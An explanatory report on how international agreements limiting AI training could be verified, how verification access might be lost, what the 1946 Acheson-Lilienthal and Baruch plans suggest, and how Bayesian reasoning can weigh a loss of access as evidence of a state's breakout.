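# Loss of verification access as a warning sign in AI agreements

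## How AI agreements would be monitored and how monitoring can be lost

In an AI agreement, states promise one another to limit what they do with artificial intelligence, for example by not training models above a certain size. Each state will want to check that the others comply. Much of that checking needs the consent of the state being checked, which lets inspectors into its data centres, leaves monitoring devices running on its chips and declares what it is doing. Together these make up verification access, and any interruption of it, whatever the cause, is a loss of access. Some designs treat a loss of access as a warning that a state has stopped complying and is moving fast towards the forbidden technology, and they fix other states' responses in advance.

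Monitoring also fails for innocent reasons. Cables break, governments expel each other's officials over unrelated quarrels, and a missile may hit the building that houses the sensors during a war. Whoever drafts an agreement has to decide beforehand how seriously to treat an interruption and how to respond to it. Nobody has tested an approach on AI, because no agreement of this kind is in force. Most of the relevant experience comes from nuclear arms control, where states have used inspectors, cameras and data exchanges for decades.

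*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft detailed enough to show what monitoring AI would involve. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published it in November 2025. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, though they concede that the political will for it does not exist. The draft is still useful to readers who disagree with them about the danger, because any agreement to limit large-scale training would face much the same verification problems.

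### Why chips and data centres

Training a modern AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training data. Engineers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Below 10^22, developers may train without asking anyone.

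The ban is strict enough that it would have outlawed training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they expect negotiators to argue over the number.

Chips are easier to track than algorithms, which people can carry out of a building in their heads. Chips are expensive and specialised, a few firms make them, and frontier development takes thousands of them in one place or closely connected. Rough arithmetic shows how much the need for so many chips helps monitoring. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, and in practice perhaps half that. At the lower rate, one chip would take about 63 years to perform 10^24 operations. Sixteen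 would take four years, a thousand about three weeks, and a hundred thousand less than six hours.

The draft therefore bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, outside a monitored facility. By the same calculation, 16 chips could pass the lower threshold of 10^22 in about two weeks, so the rule protects the ban far better than it protects the duty to ask for approval.

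To apply such a rule, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Under the draft, intelligence services and police would look for existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, informants and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites). New chips are easier to track because inspectors can count them at the few factories that make them.

Counting chips would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, then after two years a training run just under the banned size could match one that had earlier taken about nine times as much computation, and the clusters that inspectors need to find would shrink at the same rate. The draft therefore also restricts some research and calls for monitoring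 the people able to do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them.

### What a verifier would receive

The fullest survey of the methods is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research institute. It considers how states could oversee computation that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. According to the paper, a verifier has to establish both that a state's declared uses are what it claims and that there are no undeclared uses, whether at a known data centre during its spare hours or at a hidden one.

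Monitoring starts from declarations that list sites and chips and describe what each cluster has been doing. Other evidence then confirms or contradicts them. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors have continuous physical access to the chips at first, because the authors think robust checking will probably require it until better devices exist. An inspector on site can count machines and compare the cabling with the plans. It is much harder to tell what the machines are computing, and most of the technical proposals try to solve that problem.

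Some chips already have security features that, with further development, could make each chip log traces of its activity for confidential analysis. One feature, secure boot, lets a machine start only with approved software. Another, "Confidential Computing", shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine and can produce evidence of what is running. Baker and colleagues rate this approach as the most transparent method, but it requires the verifier to trust whoever designed and made the chip, which is difficult when the chip comes from the other side. Older chips without adequate security might need to be replaced.

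Alternatively, the verifier could attach separate devices that both sides have examined. One such device is a network tap on the connections between chips. Chips training a large model exchange data constantly, so the tap can show whether the traffic matches the declared job. Power meters and similar sensors give cruder information. An analyst can estimate a data centre's total computation from its electricity use and check whether the declared jobs account for it. To check that the declared jobs are genuine, the verifier would rerun samples of them on a small cluster of computers that both sides have secured.

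The remaining methods rely on people. Interviewers can question engineers and look for inconsistencies, and whistleblower programmes can give staff a protected way to report a violation. Both methods are cheap to set up, but how well they work depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

Unlike everything else on the list, national intelligence (satellites, intercepted communications, spies) needs nobody's consent. It therefore falls outside verification access, and a state can't escape it by expelling every inspector and disconnecting every sensor. The draft allows for independent intelligence efforts by the United States and China. However, third parties find such intelligence hard to check. A government that announces what its satellites have seen must either ask others to take its word or reveal some of its methods.

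Only some of these monitoring methods already exist. Intelligence services do, and interviews and whistleblower programmes have precedents in other fields and could begin with little preparation. Some on-chip security features are common, but manufacturers added them to keep out hackers rather than to convince a foreign government. The rest still had to be developed when Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Their list of unfinished work includes finding or building suitable network taps and sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, the jointly secured clusters, and methods for analysing what a tap collects. Until that work makes substantial progress, they expect a determined state to be able to get round both the on-chip and the attached devices. Scher and colleagues are similarly cautious about remote checks and note that a chip's owner could decline to install the necessary update.

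An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore probably rely on inspectors, whom a government can expel with a single order. Later agreements might use a wider range of methods. Baker and colleagues want these methods to be largely independent, so that each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. If one power meter failed, a verifier would then still have plenty of other evidence, and a state that wanted to block verification completely would have to cut off several sources at once.

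### How access is lost

Access can go in at least seven ways, which differ in who brings them about and in how easily anyone can put things right.

| Form of loss | Who causes it | How visible it is | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of one inspection | The host government, or a site manager acting alone | Inspectors know at once; the public may never hear of it | Yes, by a later visit, though the site may have changed |
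| Expulsion of inspectors | The host government | At once, and usually in public | Yes, but new teams need time to re-establish what is where |
| Telemetry cut | The host government, the site's operator, an outside attacker, or nobody (a fault) | The verifier notices the silence at once but cannot see its cause | Often within hours if the equipment is intact |
| Halt to data exchange | The host government | When the next delivery fails to arrive | Yes, if the state kept its records and sends them late |
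| Formal suspension | A government, by public notice | Fully, usually with stated reasons | Yes, by a second notice; the agreement still exists |
| Withdrawal | A government, often after a notice period | Fully | Only if the state rejoins or negotiates afresh |
| Physical destruction or isolation | An attacker, a natural disaster, or the host itself | Destruction often shows on satellite images; isolation may not | Isolation ends when someone can reach the site; destroyed devices and records may be gone for good |

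Telemetry, the data that monitored equipment sends automatically, is the hardest to interpret when it stops. When an inspection is refused, an official has made that decision, and other governments can ask the official's superiors why. A sensor may stop transmitting without anyone having decided to stop it. At least with simple equipment, a failed power supply and a deliberately cut cable can look identical to whoever receives the data. Some engineers would build chips that stop working when they lose contact or authorisation, which changes what a state gains by cutting the connection.

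Suspension and withdrawal, by contrast, are clearly deliberate, but the motive still has to be established. A state may leave an agreement because it intends to break the limits, because it believes another party already has, or because a new government campaigned against the treaty. A halt to data exchange is harder to interpret and takes longer to notice. A state that owes a declaration every six months can stop complying in January and attract no attention until June.

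Destruction differs from the other forms because the party that loses access may have caused the loss. If one member of an agreement bombs another's data centre, it may destroy the sensors it was using to monitor the site. The loss matters much more if the chips survive, because they can still be used for training. An attack that wrecks only a relay station or a cable leaves thousands of working chips unmonitored.

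Restoring a verifier's access does not recover the information they missed without it. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras between visits to maintain "continuity of knowledge," an unbroken record of where monitored items are and what people have done with them. If that record breaks, a returning inspector can describe the site's present state but has to reconstruct what happened during the gap from other evidence.

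After a gap in monitoring, inspectors can establish how many AI chips a site has more easily than how the chips were used. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so a recount will show whether any have gone missing, but not what they did in the meantime. On the arithmetic above, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in an unwatched month, thirteen times what the draft permits for a single run. The result might be a model that fits on a portable drive, since a hundred billion weights stored at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes. Electricity bills and the chips' own logs, if they are trustworthy, could help to show whether the site had been busy and with what, but recounting the chips would not reveal whether someone had taken a copy of the model out of the building.

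### Procedural breach, substantive violation and breakout

It helps to keep apart some kinds of misconduct that a loss of access tends to run together.

A procedural breach is a violation of the duty to permit checking. Suppose a government discovers a foreign spy among the visiting inspectors and responds by closing a large data centre to all of them for two months. During that time, the operators keep running existing models for banks and hospitals and train nothing above the agreement's limit. The state has broken the inspection rules while keeping the limit that those rules exist to protect, but outsiders cannot see that it has kept the limit.

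A substantive violation breaks the limit itself, and it can happen without any loss of access. Suppose a developer gets the coalition's approval for four separate training runs of 8 × 10^23 operations each, all below the ban's threshold. Each run after the first starts from the weights the previous one produced, so together they amount to a single run of 3.2 × 10^24 operations. Inspectors are on site throughout, and the telemetry is never interrupted. The developer wants a better product and has no plans to go further.

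In a breakout, a state stops complying with the agreement and moves rapidly to the forbidden capability. For example, a government expels all inspectors on a Monday, cuts the telemetry that evening, and links its largest data centres, which together hold a hundred thousand chips, for a single very large run. It has committed a procedural breach and, by Tuesday morning, a substantive violation as well. This government differs from the spy-hunting government and the devious developer in its purpose and speed.

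On that Monday, other states see roughly what they saw when the first government closed its data centre after the spying affair. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a verification procedure may never catch a violation directly, because a state with something to hide can refuse to cooperate. They suggest that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a violation. That would make the refusal punishable, but other states still would not know what it conceals.

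How long other states have to detect a breakout depends on the breakout time, which is the time a state needs to get from the start of a breakout to the forbidden capability. In the nuclear case, analysts can estimate it because they know roughly how much highly enriched uranium a bomb requires and how fast a given set of centrifuges can produce it. AI has no such fixed quantity. The hundred thousand chips in the example would pass 10^24 operations within six hours, but several companies had already trained models of that size by 2025. A run a thousand times larger would take the chips about 230 days if they worked together efficiently. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows whether the dangerous capability lies at the lower figure, the higher one or beyond both. New algorithms could also shorten the time without more chips.

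Scher and colleagues discuss breakout time as a criticism of their own plan. Because the draft lets existing chips stay in use, a state that decided to defy it might move quickly and leave others little time to intervene. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and a readiness to enforce the rules to compensate for the shorter breakout time. The plan therefore depends heavily on early warning. Monitoring can expose a secret violation but cannot stop an open one, so the draft provides for diplomacy and economic sanctions and, if those fail, other means of disrupting the project.

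States responding to a loss of access can make two errors. One is a false alarm, in which they treat a compliant state as if it were breaking out, as might easily happen to the government with the spy. The other is a missed breakout, in which they respond too late to a real one. Both errors are harder to avoid when there is less time to respond. Suppose that investigators need three weeks to explain a silent data centre and that sanctions take four months to have any effect. If the breakout time is a year, governments can wait for the investigators. If it is four months, they have to act before they know the explanation, and some of the states they act against will turn out to be compliant.

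### Where official talks stand

No government has agreed to anything like the draft. The United States and China, which would have to lead it, have so far only set up regular talks on AI. They agreed to these during President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and held the first that September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

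Days later Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two sides announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the next round was due in November. The channel can be compared to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

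The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described a dialogue in which the two countries would share AI testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") by 杨 and 王 (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

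Trump and Xi did agree that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still carried a note on 24 November that the next round of talks was due that month. It is unclear whether that round took place.

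The announced terms do not limit training, admit inspectors or put monitoring devices on chips, so the two countries do not yet have any verification access on AI to lose. Scher and colleagues expected a slow start like this. Their staged plan for a full agreement begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. Shared testing methods and an incident channel would fit in that first stage.

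## The argument that interference with monitoring is itself a danger signal

The United States and China currently have no access to each other's AI sites, but governments have considered before what losing such access would mean. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its State Department asked five consultants how the world could use atomic energy without states secretly arming. They included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. Their answer appeared that March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946). It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that appointed the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

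### Ownership in place of inspection

The consultants unanimously rejected a plan whose main safeguard was inspectors checking that states kept a promise not to build bombs. A reactor that supplies power can also produce plutonium for a bomb, so an inspector at a lawful reactor would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the plutonium. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. Few good scientists would want such a dreary job, and the inspectors would always know less than the engineers they were watching.

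Barnard and colleagues also expected officials to obstruct, threaten or bribe inspectors, or at least to be accused of it, and they thought such incidents were unavoidable. If obstruction is routine, other governments learn very little from a new case.

They instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the uranium, run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and do all research on explosives. States and companies could be licensed to keep activities the consultants judged safe, such as running small research reactors.

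Ownership affects what outsiders can conclude from an event. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation from the day it opens, and states need not argue about what the uranium is for, as they would if any state could mine it for peaceful purposes. The consultants called such a mine a "red light" that needed no further evidence, and they applied the same rule to reactors. They could think of no clearer sign of danger than interference with one of the Authority's own plants. A government that removes the Authority's staff from a plutonium reactor has no lawful work to do there, so other states need not assess its excuse. The rule also makes cheating easier to find, because spotting a prohibited operation takes less effort than catching the misuse of a permitted one.

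The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants, because a United Nations guard could offer little more than token resistance to the host country's army. They wanted the plants spread among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have similar plants within reach. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called such a seizure "a clear signal of warlike intent" that would still leave other nations able to take counter-measures. They could take over the plants on their own soil and start making bombs, which would be disastrous if they had misunderstood the first government's actions.

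The scheme needed a firm line between dangerous and safe activities. To draw it, the consultants relied on "denaturing", the idea that an additive could make nuclear fuel useless for bombs but still good for power stations. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons on governing AI, describes denaturing as highly speculative even at the time, and it did not work out. The line is even harder to draw for AI, because the chips that run a model for a hospital can often train a new one as well.

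### What Baruch added, and why the plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had made US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented an altered version there on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the idea that dangerous work by anyone except the Authority would be an unambiguous danger signal. Baruch's main addition was that the treaty should fix penalties in advance for five offences, including seizing a plant and "willful interference" with the Authority's activities. This put a procedural breach on the same list as possessing an atomic bomb. He left the size of the penalties to the negotiators but insisted that they be immediate and certain, and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them.

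Baruch's reason was lack of time. He thought that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, whereas one that seized a working plant might need 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. A debate in the Security Council could use up much of that time.

Baruch's word "willful" also meant that somebody would have to decide whether a government had intended to interfere before the penalty could follow. The consultants had wanted to avoid this with a signal that nobody had to interpret.

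Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposal that states ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and punish violators under their own laws. His proposal kept the Security Council veto. When the Commission voted on 31 December, ten members supported Baruch's plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions were enough to stop the plan because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. A history published by OSTI, the US energy department's office for scientific information, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

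Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources as a first step, while the United States could go on making bombs until a late stage. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from his archive, reports that Gromyko was certain 40 years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The quarrel over the veto probably mattered less than Baruch supposed. Critics such as Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, without a vote.

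Nobody ever tried out the danger signal, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The episode does show what states would have to give up for such a signal. The consultants had made it clear by asking states to surrender a great deal of control, and the state that most needed watching was unwilling to do so. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have given the Americans enough information without the Soviet leadership seeing it as a threat to the country's existence.

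### The argument in five premises

Without the uranium and the reactors, the argument that an AI agreement might borrow goes as follows:

1. A state that attempts a breakout must at some point interfere with the monitoring.
2. A compliant state has little reason to interfere.
3. Other states see the interference at once.
4. Enough time then remains to stop the breakout.
5. The other states will use that time.

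If all five are true, an interruption gives other governments good grounds to act and a real chance of succeeding, but each is open to objection. Compliant governments do sometimes shut inspectors out, for instance over a spying dispute. A host can interfere gradually, or feed a sensor false data, so that nobody notices when access ends. Secret preparation can leave other governments only weeks to respond when planners had expected a year. And governments that recognise the danger may still choose to wait rather than go to war or impose a trade embargo.

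The claim that a breakout must interfere with monitoring needs a fuller test. If it is false, a state can reach the forbidden capability while every inspector is working and every sensor is transmitting.

### Cheating at a secret site

A state might build an undeclared data centre and do the forbidden training there. It would then have every reason to co-operate fully with inspectors at its declared sites. The inspectors would accurately report this co-operation, and other governments would worry less.

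A state could attempt a breakout at secret sites while leaving its declared ones open to monitoring. This possibility weakens the reassurance from continued access more than it weakens the warning from lost access. Suppose a government puts the chance that a rival will attempt a breakout this year at one in ten, and a compliant rival would cut access in only one year out of 50. If every breakout required a cut, a year of unbroken access would rule out a breakout, and a cut would raise its probability to about 85 per cent. If half of all breakouts would instead take place at secret sites with no cut, a cut would still raise the probability to about 74 per cent, but a year of unbroken access would lower it only to about 5 per cent. These figures are invented, and a cut is this strong a warning only if compliant states rarely interfere with monitoring.

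The consultants of 1946 conceded that secret sites posed some risk, but argued that a bomb programme needed so many large and distinctive operations, starting with mining, that nobody could hide all of it. They also suggested that the Authority might ask an international court for access to a suspicious site that it had no right to enter. Their confidence looks excessive in hindsight, because the first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners. However, the international geologists who would have surveyed Soviet uranium under the plan were not there.

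For AI, the equivalent reply is that inspectors can count the chips. If nearly all of a country's AI chips sit in registered buildings, a government planning a large breakout has to use them where they are or move them, and it can't easily do either without disturbing the monitoring. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit, with serial numbers where available, and require them to update the register at least every 90 days. States would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until the coalition certified their destruction, which prevents a state from writing off working chips and secretly removing them.

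The draft also makes an unregistered cluster above the limit a violation, whatever its owner does with it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), a survey that cites the 1946 report on the need for early and reliable warnings, likewise treats an unauthorised data centre as a separate offence from unauthorised training. Such a rule recovers much of the clarity of the consultants' red light without putting anything under international ownership, though somebody still has to find the data centre.

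How much a state could do with hidden chips depends on how many it has and how large a training run it needs. The times below assume, as before, that an H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Scher and colleagues assume twice that speed, so their estimates for the 10^24 limit are half as long, or about 12 days for 1,000 chips and 117 days for 100. The last column gives their view of how much satellites and aircraft would help find a cluster of each size.

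| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations | Help from satellites and aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 230 days | 630 years | None |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years | Some |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6.3 years | Great |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 230 days | Great |

If the dangerous capability takes something like 10^27 operations, the reply is strong. A state would need tens of thousands of chips to reach that total within a few years, and a hidden site of that size is hard to supply, power and cool without somebody noticing. The state would probably seize chips in its declared data centres instead, and the inspectors would see it. If the danger begins near 10^24 operations, a thousand chips in a warehouse would be enough. They would cost about $31 million at the prices Scher and colleagues give, and the declared sites could stay open to inspectors. Nobody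 knows where the danger begins, so it is unclear how far the premise holds.

The reply also fails if the initial count is wrong. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, could complete a run of 10^27 operations in under eight months. Gathering them would be risky, because they would draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and a site like that needs substations and gives off a lot of heat. Wasil and colleagues list ways around this, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water or putting the data centre inside a power station. A state could also make chips at home or use older, untracked ones.

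The register would be least complete when the agreement was new. It could include the largest clusters almost immediately, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take about 100 days to reach clusters of 100 chips and into the second year to reach the smallest ones the rule covers. In those first months, access to the big data centres would provide little information about the rest of the country.

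Existing models give a cheating state a further advantage, because it could start from one instead of repeating the training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10^24 operations to train, and many of their developers had published the weights. The draft therefore caps further training of older models at 10^23 operations, but a hidden cluster of 100 chips could pass that cap in about 23 days. A single invention could also make small clusters far more useful. Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold.

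A patient government could combine the two routes. It could develop and test its methods on a small hidden cluster for a year or two, then expel the inspectors and use the declared data centres for one large final run. This breakout would still involve interference, as the premise requires, but only at the last step. Baruch anticipated this when he warned that secret preparation could make his 12 months much shorter. Expelling the inspectors would be a genuine warning, but it might leave other governments only a few weeks to respond.

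### How clear the signal would be in three AI arrangements

Jointly run data centres would come closest to the 1946 design. Wasil and colleagues mention that states could hand advanced AI development to a joint international project and outlaw it everywhere else. If the project's multinational staff ran the machines, a host government that wanted control of them would have to send in police or soldiers, remove the operators and install its own engineers, which nobody could mistake for a technical fault.

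Even so, the signal would cover only what the project owned. A host with large data centres of its own could cheat there and leave the joint ones alone. Seizing a joint AI laboratory might also yield far more than seizing a reactor would have. Baruch could hope for some months between the seizure of a plant and the first bomb, because the state that seized it would still have to produce the material and build the weapon. Soldiers who took over an AI laboratory might find a finished model on its disks, in which case the other members would be warned only after the breakout had succeeded. Spreading the data centres evenly among the members would not solve this unless no single host could get at the most dangerous models.

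In the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips stay under national control and mostly in private ownership, and inspectors are stationed at the sites. Large data centres stay in place and get monitoring equipment, while owners of small clusters move their chips into shared facilities. The host country's engineers run everything, and most of what they do is lawful. If the government expels the inspectors, the engineers can continue the lawful work, so the expulsion does not by itself reveal a forbidden purpose. Interference can also be slight, such as a late visa, a locked hall or a dispute over where a camera may point. The consultants' warning about unavoidable incidents applies fully to such cases.

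The draft makes the signal clearer by requiring written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, physically at the site, for any training run above 10^22 operations. Once the inspectors have gone, any new run of that size is illegal, whatever its purpose. Negotiators could go further and require a data centre to switch off its AI chips whenever the inspectors leave. Large data centres give off enough heat for satellites to detect, so a site that stayed warm after an expulsion would be visibly breaking the agreement, and other states would not have to guess what it was computing. But a diplomatic quarrel could then shut down the services that banks and hospitals run on those chips, and governments might refuse to sign for that reason.

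Remote telemetry without inspectors would give the least clear signal of the three. It is also the least intrusive arrangement, and probably the easiest for a suspicious government to accept. Scher and colleagues expect that chips able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state will take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be available within months. Innocent faults would also be common. If a verifier relied on 10,000 devices and each failed once in ten years, it would lose contact with nearly three a day and could not treat each loss as a breakout.

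When a monitoring device goes silent, a host with nothing to hide can usually let a technician inspect it, so a refused visit would be a much better danger signal than the silence itself. An agreement that relies on telemetry would therefore still need to give the verifier a right to visit.

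## How much a loss of access proves

When a monitored data centre goes silent, or its host turns inspectors away, other governments want to know how probable a breakout has become. The answer depends on how probable it seemed beforehand and on how much more often access fails in a breakout than under compliance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines the two. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 2 per cent becomes 2 to 98:

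odds of a breakout after the loss = odds before the loss × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of losing access if the state is breaking out, divided by the chance of losing it if the state is compliant.

### The same silence in peace and in war

The figures in this example are illustrative, because no AI agreement has produced records from which to estimate them. Suppose that in peacetime other governments put the chance that a state is breaking out at 2 per cent. If it is breaking out, there is an 80 per cent chance that it cuts access. If it is compliant, there is a 1 per cent chance that access is lost for any reason. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80, and a loss of access raises the probability of a breakout from 2 to 62 per cent. For example, among 10,000 states, 200 would be breaking out, and 160 of those would cut access. Access would also be lost in 98 of the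 9,800 compliant states, so 160 of the 258 states where access was lost would be breaking out.

Now suppose the state is at war. Its government is frightened, so the other parties start with a 5 per cent probability that it is breaking out. If it is, there is a 95 per cent chance that monitoring will be interrupted, but bombs, power failures and emergency security rules would also interrupt monitoring in 60 per cent of compliant states. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, and the probability of a breakout rises from 5 per cent to about 8. Although a breakout was more probable at the outset than in peacetime, the interruption is much weaker evidence of one, because most compliant states would experience it too.

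The result depends heavily on how often compliant states lose access. If that rate were 5 per cent instead of 1, the interruption would mean a 25 per cent chance of a breakout. If it were 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 94 per cent. Negotiators will have no good estimate of the rate for years, because an agreement with 20 members and a true rate of 1 per cent a year would produce only one innocent interruption every five years on average.

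In wartime, continued monitoring is much stronger evidence of compliance than a loss of monitoring is of breakout. On the wartime figures, only 5 per cent of states breaking out would leave monitoring running, compared with 40 per cent of compliant states, so working sensors would lower the probability of breakout from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

### Several silent channels

Verifiers want many separate sources of evidence, but a single event can cut off all of them. A government can expel the inspectors and disconnect the power meters with one order, and a missile strike on a relay station can also cut off access. Losing every source at once is therefore less damning than it would be if the sources failed independently.

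The table adds such shared causes to the example. In a compliant state, each channel has a 2 per cent chance of failing by itself, and two of the columns also include some chance that one event silences all the channels. A state that is breaking out silences every channel together, with the same probabilities as before.

| Number of channels, all silent | Peace, no shared cause possible | Peace, 1% chance of a shared cause | War, 60% chance of a shared cause |
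|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 98% | 61% | 8% |
| 3 | 99.95% | 62% | 8% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 62% | 8% |

When a shared cause could cut off every channel, losing a third channel adds almost no evidence and losing seven more adds none. However many channels are lost, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed one divided by the chance that a shared cause cuts them all off in a compliant state. This limit is 100 for the peacetime case and about 1.7 for the war.

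Unanimous evidence can even reduce confidence, as Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. They used experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect about half the time and, by their estimate, an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. They assumed that one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that 90 per cent of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt never reaches 95 per cent, however many witnesses agree. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees lowers it, because people with ordinary memories rarely all agree and a botched line-up becomes the better explanation.

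A government that wanted to hide one training run would need to cut off the verifier's access only at the sites it was using. If the meters at every small university cluster stop in the same minute, a failed power grid or a severed cable becomes a more likely explanation. But a careful cheater might cause a nationwide outage to make the loss of access look accidental.

Analysts can build these dependencies into a formal model. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) does so for an imaginary nuclear inspection, based on a design by a verification group at AWE, Britain's nuclear weapons establishment. The network links the chance that the host has tampered with the measuring devices to the chance that it has replaced a warhead with a fake source, since a host would try the swap only if it expected the fake to pass the devices' tests. An AI verifier could use the same method to model how its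 sensors depend on the same power supply and cables. The most useful extra channel is one that the suspected cause could not have disabled, such as a satellite that measures heat from the building.

### The probability at which to act

Governments still have to decide what to do with a figure like 62 per cent or 8. Let p be the probability of a breakout, F the cost of a false alarm and M the extra cost of a missed breakout, meaning the harm that a timely response would have prevented. Acting means a loss of F with probability 1 − p. Waiting means a loss of M with probability p. Acting is better on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

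p > F / (F + M)

If a missed breakout is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 per cent, and governments should act on the peacetime interruption but not the wartime one. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent, and they should act on both. Anyone who regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, as Scher and colleagues do, would probably set M higher still.

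A threshold of 1 per cent is awkward because it implies that governments should have been acting before any sensor failed, when the probability of a breakout in the example was already 2 per cent in peacetime and 5 per cent in war. Restraint would be justified only with working access, which would lower the probability to 0.4 per cent in peacetime and 0.7 per cent in war. If acting meant bombing, a government following the formula would bomb any rival that nobody could monitor.

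That absurdity comes from treating "acting" as a single decision, when each possible response has its own F and M. Asking for a visit within two days might do 1 unit of harm if the state is innocent (F) and prevent 99 if it is not (M), which gives a threshold of 1 per cent. An embargo might do 100 units of harm and prevent 300, for a threshold of 25 per cent. At a probability of 8 per cent, governments should ask for the visit but not impose the embargo. A drastic step also has a smaller M if a milder step might stop the breakout first, because M then includes only the harm that the milder step would fail to prevent.

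Less drastic steps, such as asking to send a visiting team, also produce evidence. Suppose that after the peacetime interruption a compliant state would admit the team nine times in ten, and a state breaking out only one time in ten. A refusal would raise the probability of a breakout from 62 per cent to 94, and admission would lower it to 15. A government that went straight to the drastic step would act without that information, while there was still a 38 per cent chance that its target was compliant.

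Investigating a loss of access takes time, and the delay may matter more later in an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two rival countries, a leader and a follower, stop developing more capable AI while their computing power keeps growing. In its illustrative figures, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch the paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. A month of investigation would therefore use up 8 per cent of the catch-up time at the start and 17 per cent after two years.

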